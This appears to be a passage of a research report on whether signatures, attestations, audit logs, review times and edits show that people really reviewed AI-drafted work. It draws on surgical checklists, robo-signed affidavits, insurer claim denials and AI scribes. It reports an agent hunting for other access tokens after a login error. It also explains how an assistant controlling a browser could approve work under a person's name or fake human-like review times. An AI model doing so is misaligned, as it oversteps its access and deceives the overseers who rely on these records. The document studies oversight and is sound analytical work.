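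A written rationale is better evidence of an official's involvement when it includes a detail from outside the file. A letter to a job seeker might say that the person's forklift licence expired in March. The official's manager can check that against the file, which supports the decision but doesn't show who read the file. If the letter mentions something that the job seeker said on the telephone and nobody wrote down, an AI assistant working from the file could not have supplied it, and the job seeker can confirm the conversation.

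### When the AI draft is the better text

AI drafting can make written rationales more thorough. A tired reviewer with forty cases to finish may write "agree, criteria met", while an assistant can list every criterion, cite the relevant document and mention the opposing evidence. This gives the job seeker a fuller explanation and gives more information to a colleague who takes over the case.

A randomised study of more than 20,000 peer reviews at ICLR 2025, described by Kim and colleagues, provides some support for this. Some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts, and 27% of them revised their reviews. The revised versions were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative.

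The gains at ICML 2026 were smaller. Papers under the permissive policy received reviews that were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing the process rated those reviews slightly higher. The difference in ratings halved after the researchers adjusted for length, and it disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers assigned to different policies. Length can also mislead raters. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

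More complete text can be a better record of the case but weaker evidence that anyone reviewed it. A hospital might reasonably accept that tradeoff for a routine summary, provided it stops counting the summary as proof of oversight.

A fuller rationale can also make a decision harder to challenge. An assistant can produce a sound justification for almost any recommendation, including one that the official accepted without thinking. Some ICML respondents considered it inappropriate to use a language model to justify a decision already made. Every fact in a letter written this way may be correct, but the letter misleads the job seeker about how the official reached the decision. An appeal that disproves the stated reasons may then miss the real one, which was that the official followed the system.

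It matters whether the person or the AI writes first. At ICLR 2025, reviewers wrote their own drafts before the AI commented, so they had to form a view first. An official could likewise write two sentences of reasons before the assistant expands them, and the office could keep both versions. Writing the short version would still take some of the thinking that writing the full reasons used to require. But the short version would be good evidence of that thinking only if the office could tell that the official wrote it without help.

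## Signatures, approvals and attestations

A sign-off looks the same whether the official studied the file for an hour or never opened it, whereas written reasons at least have to refer to the case.

A sign-off still identifies the account that approved something and the time of the approval. It usually establishes who has to answer for the result, which is a large part of what Medicare wants from a doctor's signature. A well-designed system also ties the sign-off to the exact version approved. On GitHub, an engineer's approval can remain in place after a coding agent changes the code again, unless the team has turned on a setting that cancels old approvals.

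None of this shows whether the signer paid attention, understood the work or formed an independent judgement. An attestation, in which the signer states that they did or checked something, may not show this either. For example, UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide to AI scribes, suggests that doctors declare they have "reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter", but a template can add that sentence to every note.

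### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist for surgical teams. *Surgical checklists* (Treadwell, Lucas and Tsou, 2013) describes a 22-item version with three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. In a trial at eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after they adopted the checklist, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals had good reason to require the checklist and to keep records of its use.

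*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared compliance records with what teams did at a children's hospital. The hospital reported excellent compliance. According to *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists* (Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues, 2017), an auditor found that teams completed more than half of the items on only 4 of 142 checklists. A compliance record that appears for nearly every operation has a likelihood ratio close to one, because it appears whether or not the team did the checks.

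Some staff may have recorded an item because they honestly believed a colleague had dealt with it. When Levy and colleagues surveyed the staff, many were unsure when to do each check and who was supposed to prompt it. But in interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several health professionals said that colleagues marked incomplete checklists as complete.

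*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist ticks with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. One nurse ticked the items in the EHR on behalf of the whole team. On average, the nurse marked 89% of the items as complete, while the recordings supported 47%.

| Item | Operations with a tick | Operations where staff said it aloud at the right time |
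|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 39 | 45 |
| Known allergies | 40 | 37 |
| Type of operation, before anaesthesia | 45 | 27 |
| Risk of airway problems | 32 | 15 |
| Team introductions | 43 | 3 |
| Surgical site marked | 29 | 0 |

In at least 31 operations, the nurse ticked all eight items due just before the incision. The team did not say all eight aloud at that stage in any of the recorded operations.

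The 47% figure understates how much the staff did, because an item counted only if somebody said it at the right time. Staff checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but rarely said so aloud. They counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early to meet the study's criteria. Silent checks don't serve one purpose of the checklist, though, which is to make sure the whole team hears the same information.

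The published totals are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for single items. The nurse ticked the item on the risk of airway problems in 11 of the 15 operations where staff discussed it (73%) and in 21 of the other 30, where they did not (70%). The ratio is about 1.05, so the tick was almost no evidence that the discussion took place. The sample is small and comes from a single operating room.

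Ticks can be somewhat more informative. *The antibiotic checklist* compared 7,881 answers on a checklist for prescribing antibiotics with the care patients received. Staff ticked "yes" for 93% of the actions they had taken and 38% of those they had not, a ratio of about 2.4. That is still too low to count as support on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale. The ratio also varied by item. For the item on following local prescribing guidelines, 45% of all answers were "yes" when staff had not followed them.

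Unreliable ticks can mislead research as well as audits. Møller and colleagues discuss a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. The hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of operations, but deaths and complications did not fall. Critics pointed out that the 98% was self-reported. Without better evidence of what the teams did, nobody could tell whether the checklist had failed or the teams had not used it properly.

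Practice can improve when someone observes it and gives feedback. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes how Levy's group followed up its findings with safety workshops, a redesigned checklist and report cards. Trained observers watched 873 operations over three years. The median number of completed items rose from 4 of 14 to all 14, and the share of operations with all items completed rose from 0% to 61%. Observers were also present in the first year, so their presence alone doesn't explain the rise. But the teams may have been less thorough in operations that nobody observed.

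### Affidavits signed in bulk

A sworn statement should be better evidence than a tick, because lying under oath is a crime. In many US states, a lender must go to court before repossessing a home. Before 2010, lenders routinely proved the debt with an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's account.

In 2010 the public learned that employees at several large mortgage companies had been signing these affidavits in bulk without checking the accounts, a practice newspapers called robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That is about one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

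The signatures were often genuine, and many of the borrowers probably did owe the money, but the affidavits were misleading because courts relied on them as the word of someone who had looked at the records. Lawyers defending homeowners uncovered the problem, which no single affidavit revealed, by questioning the signers under oath about how they worked.

The mortgage companies needed only templates and a few employees to sign the affidavits. An AI assistant could now prepare a different affidavit for each borrower, with the correct balance and payment history, and an employee could still sign each one in a few seconds.

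### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents have created a new kind of bulk sign-off. Coding agents run commands on the user's computer, some of which can delete files or send data elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

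Like the 95% agreement rate among Spanish police officers, these figures could come from careful or careless reviewers. If 3% of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer and someone who refuses 3% at random would both approve 97%.

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to refuse some things. But this doesn't show that they neglected the command prompts, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they have changed their minds about what they want.

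Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval was therefore weak evidence that a command was safe, and it became weaker as the session went on.

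The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the results while announcing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most prompts by default. Even so, 13.6% is too far from reliable review for these doubts to explain the gap.

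People also approve differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let an AI agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Over the same period, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%.

These figures may reflect complacency among experienced users, or those users may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which could be better oversight than clicking through prompts. An auditor who counted approvals would conclude that experienced users were supervising less, and could be wrong.

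Some approvals are standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. If a log lists such commands only as "allowed", a reader can't assume a person saw any of them.

### When an assistant can use the account

An assistant that can act through a person's account can sign off on work as that person. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant that controls a web browser to "deal with the review queue". The browser is logged in to GitHub, so the assistant can open each change and click "approve". GitHub receives the same request it would have received if the engineer had clicked, and lists the approval under the engineer's name.

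The engineer may not have intended to give the assistant that power. In one example of agent misbehaviour that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens, the codes that programs use in place of a password. An agent that finds an engineer's token can do whatever the token permits, and the resulting records may carry the engineer's name.

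Organisations can make an account harder for others to use, but each method has limits. A password shows only that whoever logged in knew it. After login, the browser usually keeps a token so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again, and an assistant working in that browser doesn't have to enter it either.

A hardware key is a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. At login, the website sends the key a random number, and the key uses the secret to compute a reply that the website can verify. Many keys reply only after someone touches them, and some also require a PIN or fingerprint. An AI assistant can't touch the key, so a reply that requires a touch is good evidence that a person was present. But if the website requires the key only at login, a touch at 9 a.m. isn't evidence that a person gave an approval at 4 p.m.

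A digital signature ties an approval to an exact version of a document. The signer's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the document, and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since. This is much better evidence of which version was signed than a scanned signature. But software does the calculation, so an AI assistant with access to an unlocked key can sign any document.

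A company could combine these methods by giving the assistant its own account without the right to approve anything, requiring a fresh touch of the key for each approval, and digitally signing the exact version. An auditor could then be fairly confident that the engineer, or someone holding the engineer's key, was present and approved that version. But the engineer could still touch the key thirty times in a row without reading what they were approving, much as the testers clicked through the agent's prompts.

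### Liability as a reason to check

The strongest argument for signatures is that they make a particular person answerable for mistakes, which gives that person a reason to read before signing. If that reason is strong enough, most signed work will have had a real review, even though signing takes only a second.

For a signer who thinks only about costs, the argument works if

q × F > c

where c is the value of the time saved by skipping the check, F is the penalty, and q is the chance that skipping leads to the penalty. That chance depends on how often the work contains an error and how often somebody finds it.

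Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and checking every citation in an AI-drafted filing takes two hours, so skipping the check saves $600. If 5% of such filings contain an invented citation and the court or the other side notices 80% of those, a lawyer who skips the check will be penalized 4% of the time. Checking is then worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $15,000 ($600 ÷ 0.04). A $5,000 fine has an expected cost of only $200, but if the lawyer would also lose $45,000 in future work, the expected cost rises to $2,000, which is more than the $600 saved.

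Court filings are a good test because the liability is personal and errors are easy to prove. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. The filing cited court decisions that did not exist, and LoDuca had not read any of the cases cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

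*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion post on a European Commission forum, points to filings from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, that contained invented citations. It presents them as conclusive proof that human review cannot catch AI errors.

That claim is too strong. The episode shows that liability and a famous name don't guarantee that a signer has checked the filing. But lawyers who find an invented citation and delete it leave no public record, so the known cases can't show how many signers check their filings. Without liability, there might be many more filings with invented citations.

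Court filings also suit the argument unusually well, because the other side has a motive to look up every citation and each takes only a few minutes to check. A doctor who signs a note recording an examination that never happened has no opponent checking it. The patient may never read the note, and the finding will usually be correct anyway. The chance that anyone discovers a skipped review depends mainly on whether the organisation looks for one. If it rarely does, even a large penalty may have little effect.

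More accurate AI further weakens the incentive to check. If only 0.5% of the lawyer's drafts contained an invented citation, the penalty would have to exceed $150,000 to justify the same two hours of checking. Skipping the check would also do less harm on average, so it might be reasonable. But the signature would then be weaker evidence that the lawyer had checked anything.

Liability can also fall on someone who has little control over the work. Treadwell and colleagues report that some nurses worried about being legally responsible for complications that occurred after they had signed the surgical checklist. If a nurse can't make a surgeon stop and listen, refusing to sign delays the operation, while ticking every box at least produces a record that everything was in order.

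### General and specific attestations

An organisation can ask signers to accept responsibility for the whole result, or to confirm particular checks. State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), guidance dated 16 June for state employees who use AI, does some of each. For low-risk internal work, it tells reviewers to check the most important facts and conclusions, including:

- names, dates, amounts and thresholds;
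- references to policies and other citations;
- any conclusions or recommendations.

Before releasing the work, the reviewer should be able to honestly accept responsibility for it in a statement that includes the words "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

A busy employee can see from the list where to look, but not from a general instruction to "review the output". The closing statement is weaker evidence because it is about who takes the blame. An employee who has checked nothing can make it truthfully if they are willing to take the risk.

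The guidance also accepts ordinary approvals, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, as sufficient documentation in many cases. A separate log of reviews is optional. This reduces paperwork, which may well be a reasonable tradeoff for an internal summary. But a closed ticket doesn't show which of the listed facts the employee checked, so an auditor sees only a general sign-off even when the employee followed the specific instructions. The state requires more detailed plans for higher-risk uses.

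Suppose the official's letter gives the wrong end date for a job seeker's last job. The mistake would not contradict a signed statement that says "I take responsibility for this letter". But if the official had signed "I compared the employment dates with the employer's certificate", it would be strong evidence that the comparison was careless or never happened. A specific attestation is therefore easier to disprove, which should also make the official more cautious about signing it.

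The surgical checklists were about as specific as an attestation can be, and staff still ticked items that nobody had mentioned. A form could ask the official to type in the date from the certificate instead of ticking a box, which would once have forced them to open the document. Now an AI assistant with access to the file can fill in that field too. An auditor could still check the typed date against the certificate, but the date would no longer show that the official had opened the document.

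## Activity logs and review times

Doctors write their own notes and attestations, so a doctor who signs a draft four seconds after opening it can still attest to a careful review. But software records the opening and the signing in the audit log, and the doctor usually can't alter those entries, which contradict the attestation.

### One note in the log

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a 168-word note during a morning visit and the doctor signs it that afternoon. A detailed log might contain these entries:

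| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:32 | The scribe saves its draft | The scribe's account; entry method "automated" |
| 14:02:10 | The doctor opens the note | The doctor's account; access type "view"; the computer's network address |
| 14:02:34 | The doctor scrolls to the end | Position on the page, if the software records scrolling |
| 14:02:46 | The doctor adds a sentence | Access type "edit"; entry method "keyboard" |
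| 14:03:05 | The doctor signs | Signature, tied to this version |
| 16:41:20 | The doctor corrects a dose | An amendment, with the signed version kept |

The opening entry is evidence that someone using the doctor's account had the note on a screen. The scrolling entry is evidence that the end of the note was on the screen too, but not that anyone read it. An auditor can tell from the entry method whether the doctor typed the extra sentence, dictated it or pasted it from an older note.

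The signature entry can be misleading because some systems close a note automatically after a set period. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the doctor clicked "sign" or the software closed the note.

The log doesn't record how long the review took, so an auditor has to subtract the opening time from the signing time, which gives 55 seconds here. If different computers recorded the two events and their clocks disagreed by half a minute, the true figure would be either 25 or 85 seconds.

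### What hospital logs recorded

The most detailed survey of these logs is now old. HHS OIG's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) surveyed 864 hospitals that had received federal payments for using EHRs. The survey ran from October 2012 to January 2013, and 95% of the hospitals replied.

| What the log recorded | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| Date, time and user | 100% |
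| Type of access, such as viewing or editing | 96% |
| Each signature or automatic closing of a note | 92% |
| The original author, when one person entered data for another | 67% |
| The network address of the user's computer | 61% |
| Each time a user switched the log off | 61% |
| The original author, date and time of copied text | 49% |
| The method of entry, such as typing or pasting | 44% |

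Nearly every hospital could find out who had edited a note and when, but more than half could not tell from the log whether that person had typed or pasted a phrase such as "lungs clear". Auditors of cloned notes most needed that information.

Many hospitals also said they could tamper with their logs. 44% could delete them, 33% could disable them and 11% could edit them. They said they restricted these abilities to certain users, such as system administrators or the software vendor. Nearly all hospitals (96%) said their logs ran at all times, but in about four hospitals in ten, the log would not have recorded that someone had switched it off.

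The hospitals described their own systems, and nobody verified their answers. All four EHR vendors the office interviewed said users could not disable the logs in their products, although one added that a programmer could. Either the hospitals that reported otherwise used different products, or some of the hospitals or vendors were mistaken. Only 4% of the hospitals had completely switched to electronic progress notes, so much of the writing happened on paper or by dictation, where the EHR could not log it.

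Investigators also visited eight hospitals, and none of them used its logs to look for fraud. Staff searched the logs for privacy breaches, such as an employee looking up a celebrity or a relative. Hospitals blamed a lack of staff and training, but they also had little financial reason to search for their own inflated bills. Outsiders with more reason to look usually couldn't, because 96% of the hospitals that gave outside organisations access to their records didn't let them see the logs. Only three of Medicare's 18 contractors reported using logs.

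### The 2007 recommendations

The survey measured hospitals against advice that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) had commissioned. ONC, which oversees the certification of EHR software, hired RTI International, a research institute, to work out how EHRs could prevent fraud and error. RTI's *Recommended Requirements for Enhancing Data Quality in Electronic Health Records* (2007) made 14 recommendations, drawn up with a panel of experts from healthcare, insurance and software. HHS OIG later compared them with the 2014 certification criteria, which hospitals' software had to meet from October 2013 for the hospitals to qualify for the federal payments.

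| RTI's recommendation | 2014 certification criteria |
|---|---|
| Show how each entry got into the note: typing, speech recognition, dictation, default text, a template, copying or import | No specific requirement |
| When an assistant enters data for a clinician, record the identity of both | No specific requirement |
| Keep the signed original and treat later changes as amendments | The log must track changes and point to the original |
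| Keep the log running whenever anyone can view or update a record | On by default, but authorised users may disable it |

The criteria protected the signed version reasonably well but left out the two recommendations that would have most helped an auditor determine who wrote it. ONC replied that some of RTI's ideas had "generated much debate" and that others needed more study. It agreed to propose a rule requiring logs to run at all times, but pointed out that it had no legal power over how hospitals used software after certification. It also doubted that a test could prove a log never stops.

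To address that last problem, RTI had recommended that when a log fails, as logs sometimes will, anyone examining it should be able to tell from the log alone whether users changed records while it was off.

Later rules kept the emphasis on security. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* requires certified software to let a user produce a "forensic reconstruction of events" after a security incident. That takes a good record of who had access to what, but someone investigating a data breach has little need to know whether a doctor pasted a paragraph.

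In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these criteria for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports, among others, according to its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. The final rule is milder, cutting 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, adds that every privacy and security requirement survived, which would include those on logs. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

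RTI's neglected recommendations have become more useful since AI scribes arrived. Its list of entry methods predates language models, so it would need a new category for AI-drafted text. Its rule about assistants could cover AI scribes with almost no change. The log would record the scribe as the author of the draft and the doctor as the person who signed it, so later readers would not mistake the draft for the doctor's own writing.

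### How long a note takes to read

Review times are useful mainly because reading takes a minimum amount of time. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, studied 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital where doctors used an AI scribe. The median draft was 168 words long. The researchers assumed that doctors read at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for adults, which gives

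168 ÷ 238 × 60 ≈ 42 seconds

A doctor who signed this draft after 5 seconds would have had to read about 2,000 words a minute to finish it, so the log rules out a full reading in that session. A doctor who signed after 60 seconds had enough time to read it, but may have spent that time on something else, such as a phone call.

However carefully the software measures time, a short review time can be strong evidence that a review was skipped, while a long one may be only weak evidence that it took place. Suppose 40% of skipped reviews and no real ones end within 5 seconds, while 30% of skipped reviews and 60% of real ones last more than a minute. A review that ends within 5 seconds was then certainly skipped. A time of more than a minute is only weak evidence of a real review, because it is just twice as common among real reviews as among skipped ones (60 ÷ 30).

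An auditor shouldn't use 42 seconds as the cut-off, because that is how long an average reader needs. Someone who reads 400 words a minute would finish in 25 seconds, so a signature after 30 seconds doesn't show that the signer failed to read the whole note. The cut-off also has to vary with the length of the note. The middle half of the Melbourne drafts ran from 133 to 219 words, which would take about 34 to 55 seconds to read at average speed.

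A very short review time can also have an innocent explanation. The doctor may have read the draft in the scribe's app before it reached the EHR, and an engineer may have read a code change in a separate editor and opened the website only to approve it. Before accusing anyone, an auditor should look for an earlier session or another program where the person could have read the material.

Reading is also only the first part of a review. A doctor may read every word of a note without comparing the listed medicines with the prescriptions, and an engineer can read a function in a minute but need an hour to work out whether it is correct. Reading time is the minimum needed to look at the material. An auditor who wants evidence of judgement would have to set a much higher minimum, and would be much less certain what it should be.

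The Melbourne figures also show how much time doctors could save by not reading the drafts. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated that the scribe saved an average typist 7.1 hours over the 248 notes, after allowing 3.1 hours for reading the drafts, which they calculated rather than measured. Doctors who signed without reading would have saved 10.2 hours, so a hospital that judges a scribe only by time saved would get its best results from the doctors who check least.

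### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on review times at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on the company's list of acceptable matches, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

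Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At the reading speed used in Melbourne, a doctor could read about five words in that time.

Some claims may have received a proper review, but the average review time limits how many. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes two minutes, the doctors could have properly reviewed only 3,000 claims in that time, or 1% of them, even if they spent no time on the rest. A total like this is much harder to explain innocently than one fast signature. The same arithmetic was evidence against the mortgage employee who signed 10,000 documents a month.

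Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said that PxDx did not involve AI, and that it sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments by checking that doctors had submitted the right codes. It also said that the checks took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care, and that denials could be appealed.

This reply is mostly about how much review the claims needed. If the only question was whether two codes matched, a second may have been enough, but then software could answer it and the doctor's sign-off added nothing. A patient whose plan promised a doctor's decision on medical necessity could reasonably have expected a closer review. A denial after treatment can also leave the patient with the bill.

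Patients in California filed a proposed class action in federal court in July 2023, arguing that Cigna had denied claims without the individual medical review by a doctor they were owed. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to continue. A ruling at that stage concerns whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it occurred, so it doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

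Patients could not have discovered the problem from their denial letters, because a letter does not show how long the doctor spent. The evidence was in the company's internal records, and the public learned of it only when journalists obtained those records.

### How review times lose their value

Activity logs record clicks and keystrokes, but people can read without doing either. If a doctor opens a note, goes to see a patient and comes back nine minutes later to sign, the raw log shows a nine-minute review. Software can stop counting after, say, 30 seconds without activity, but it would then also stop counting while a doctor carefully reads a long paragraph. Automatic logoff, which more than 98% of the surveyed hospitals used, limits only the longest periods of inactivity.

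Time targets create a larger problem. If a hospital announces that it will question any note signed in under 45 seconds, a doctor in a hurry can open the note, answer an email and sign after 50. The log then loses its very short review times, which were the only ones that gave strong evidence of whether a doctor had read the note. A doctor could also open thirty notes in separate windows, wait ten minutes and sign them all. Each note would meet the target, though an auditor who looked at the whole session would see that all thirty reviews took place during the same ten minutes.

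Doctors who signed notes without reading them used to have to spend time waiting if they wanted the log to show a plausible review time. Now an AI assistant that operates the doctor's browser can open each note, scroll through it at the speed of a human reader, pause over the assessment and sign, while the doctor does something else. The network address might reveal the assistant if it runs on a distant server, but not if it works in a browser on the doctor's own computer. Suspiciously regular timing is another clue, but an assistant can easily vary it.

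With an AI assistant that can write the record, a logged review time of 60 seconds could be as common for skipped reviews as for real ones. A signature logged after 5 seconds would still be strong evidence that the reviewer skipped the review, but only careless reviewers would leave that evidence.

Hospitals can slow this decline by giving AI assistants their own accounts, as RTI recommended for human assistants. They can also keep the time threshold confidential and use the log only to choose which notes to examine more closely, so that reviewers have less to gain from meeting the threshold. Neither measure stops someone who is determined to let an assistant use their account.

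### Who keeps the log

A log is weaker evidence when the organisation under review controls it, and hospitals usually keep their own logs. RTI recommended that users be unable to delete or alter entries, but a restriction in the software doesn't stop the people who administer it from doing so.

Tamper-evident storage makes alterations detectable. One common design chains the entries together with hashes, which digital signatures also use:

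hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the function that computes the hash. If an administrator changes the signing time in entry 500, the entry's hash changes and no longer fits entry 501. The administrator could recompute every hash from 500 onwards, so the hospital has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. A rewritten chain would then not match the outsider's copy. The outsider can make this comparison without seeing the patients' records.

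This method protects entries only after the hospital has sent a hash that covers them, so if it sends one every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to make changes. The method also can't restore anything, so if the hospital deletes the log, the outsider can prove that it existed but not what it contained. A chain of hashes also preserves false entries as well as true ones, including the minute of reading that an assistant faked.

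An outside custodian could instead keep a full copy of the log that would survive deletion of the original. But the copy would show which patients saw which doctors, and thieves would have a second place to steal that information from. The custodian may also depend on the hospital for its fees. Even an independent custodian receives only what the hospital's software sends, so an event the software never recorded would be missing from both copies.

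### The cost to workers

Detailed logs are also a form of workplace surveillance. RTI International acknowledged that access to so much detail could violate physicians' rights. It recommended strict limits, under which auditors would have read-only access to only the parts of the log covered by a specific audit.

Such limits matter for oversight as well as privacy. A record of every pause shows who takes breaks and who reads slowly, perhaps because of dyslexia or because they are working in a second language. If managers can use it to rank staff by speed, careful reviewers have a reason to hurry. Robodebt's volume targets put similar pressure on staff, and those targets did not depend on recording how staff scrolled.

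Much of the detail in activity logs has little value as evidence. To identify a note that was signed 5 seconds after it was opened, an auditor needs only the opening time, the signing time and the length of the note. Scrolling data add little once an AI assistant can scroll, and RTI's list of minimum log contents did not include them.

How long an organisation keeps the log involves a similar tradeoff. Deleting the data quickly protects workers better, but patients and job seekers may challenge a decision years later. RTI recommended keeping logs as long as the clinical records, and 67% of the surveyed hospitals kept theirs indefinitely. The EU's AI Act will require only six months for the logs of high-risk systems, unless other law requires longer. A hospital could reasonably delete keystroke and scrolling data after a few weeks and keep the opening and signing times for as long as it keeps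 the note.

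## Edits, overrides and disagreements

An activity log can show that a doctor had a note open for a minute, but not what the doctor did in that time. A change to the text looks like better evidence, because a doctor who corrects a dose from 50 mg to 500 mg must have seen the dose and compared it with something, if only memory. UTHealth Houston tells auditors of AI-drafted notes to ask whether the doctor made any edits and whether doctors are signing notes unchanged.

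An unchanged note is harder to interpret than an edited one, because the AI's draft may have been right or the doctor may not have read it. An edited note can also mislead if the doctor tidied the wording but missed a mistake. Auditors can examine either possibility only if the organisation keeps the AI's first draft.

### Errors and edits at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured errors and edits during a trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered produced 7,545 notes with the scribe. They assessed 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

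Physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation, such as a spouse's anxiety medication. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated as risking serious harm. One draft added an unplanned instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The true error rates may be higher, since physicians could not report errors they overlooked.

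The scribe's vendor supplied edit data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) entirely unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The vendor calculated the figure as

share changed = (words added + replaced + deleted) ÷ words in the final note

The percentage of words changed measures the size of an edit but not its importance. Correcting one digit of a dose in a 168-word note changes 0.6% of the words, while adding 20 words of courtesies to a 180-word draft changes 10% of the final text.

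Taylor and colleagues did not match errors to edits note by note, so their study can't show whether the edits removed the errors. Nobody edited 14.9% of the notes, and 5.3% of the drafts had serious errors. If both samples were typical of the trial, the unedited notes could have included all of the drafts with serious errors or none of them.

The totals suggest that many edits had little to do with errors. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed but edited 85% of the notes with edit data. If the samples are comparable, physicians edited at least 53% of notes despite having no concerns about the draft (68 + 85 − 100). The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed, but changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Only three of these specialists took part, so this may reflect personal habits.

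The researchers suggest monitoring the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. But the share of unedited notes would also rise if the vendor improved the scribe. A hospital would have to keep measuring errors in the drafts to tell the two causes apart.

### Following an error into the signed note

A linked analysis would follow each error from the draft to the signed note. Someone would compare the draft with the recording of the visit, list the errors, and check which ones remained after the doctor signed. The main result would be the catch rate:

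catch rate = errors removed before signing ÷ errors in the drafts

Suppose two clinics each produce 1,000 notes, with the same shares of unedited notes and serious errors as at UC Davis. Suppose also that no draft has more than one serious error.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with no edits | 149 | 149 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 53 | 53 |
| Doctor edited the note and removed the error | 48 | 8 |
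| Doctor edited the note but left the error | 3 | 30 |
| Doctor made no edits | 2 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 91% | 15% |

A report on unedited notes would make the clinics look identical. At Clinic B, two-thirds of the surviving errors are in notes that a doctor edited, and an auditor who examined only unedited notes would miss them. Taylor and colleagues plan to correlate the vendor's edit data with physicians' ratings, which would show whether physicians edit bad drafts more. But a physician can rewrite half of a bad draft and still leave its worst error in place.

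In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied an older technology, using 217 notes that doctors at two US healthcare organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcript from each recording and compared all three versions of each note with it.

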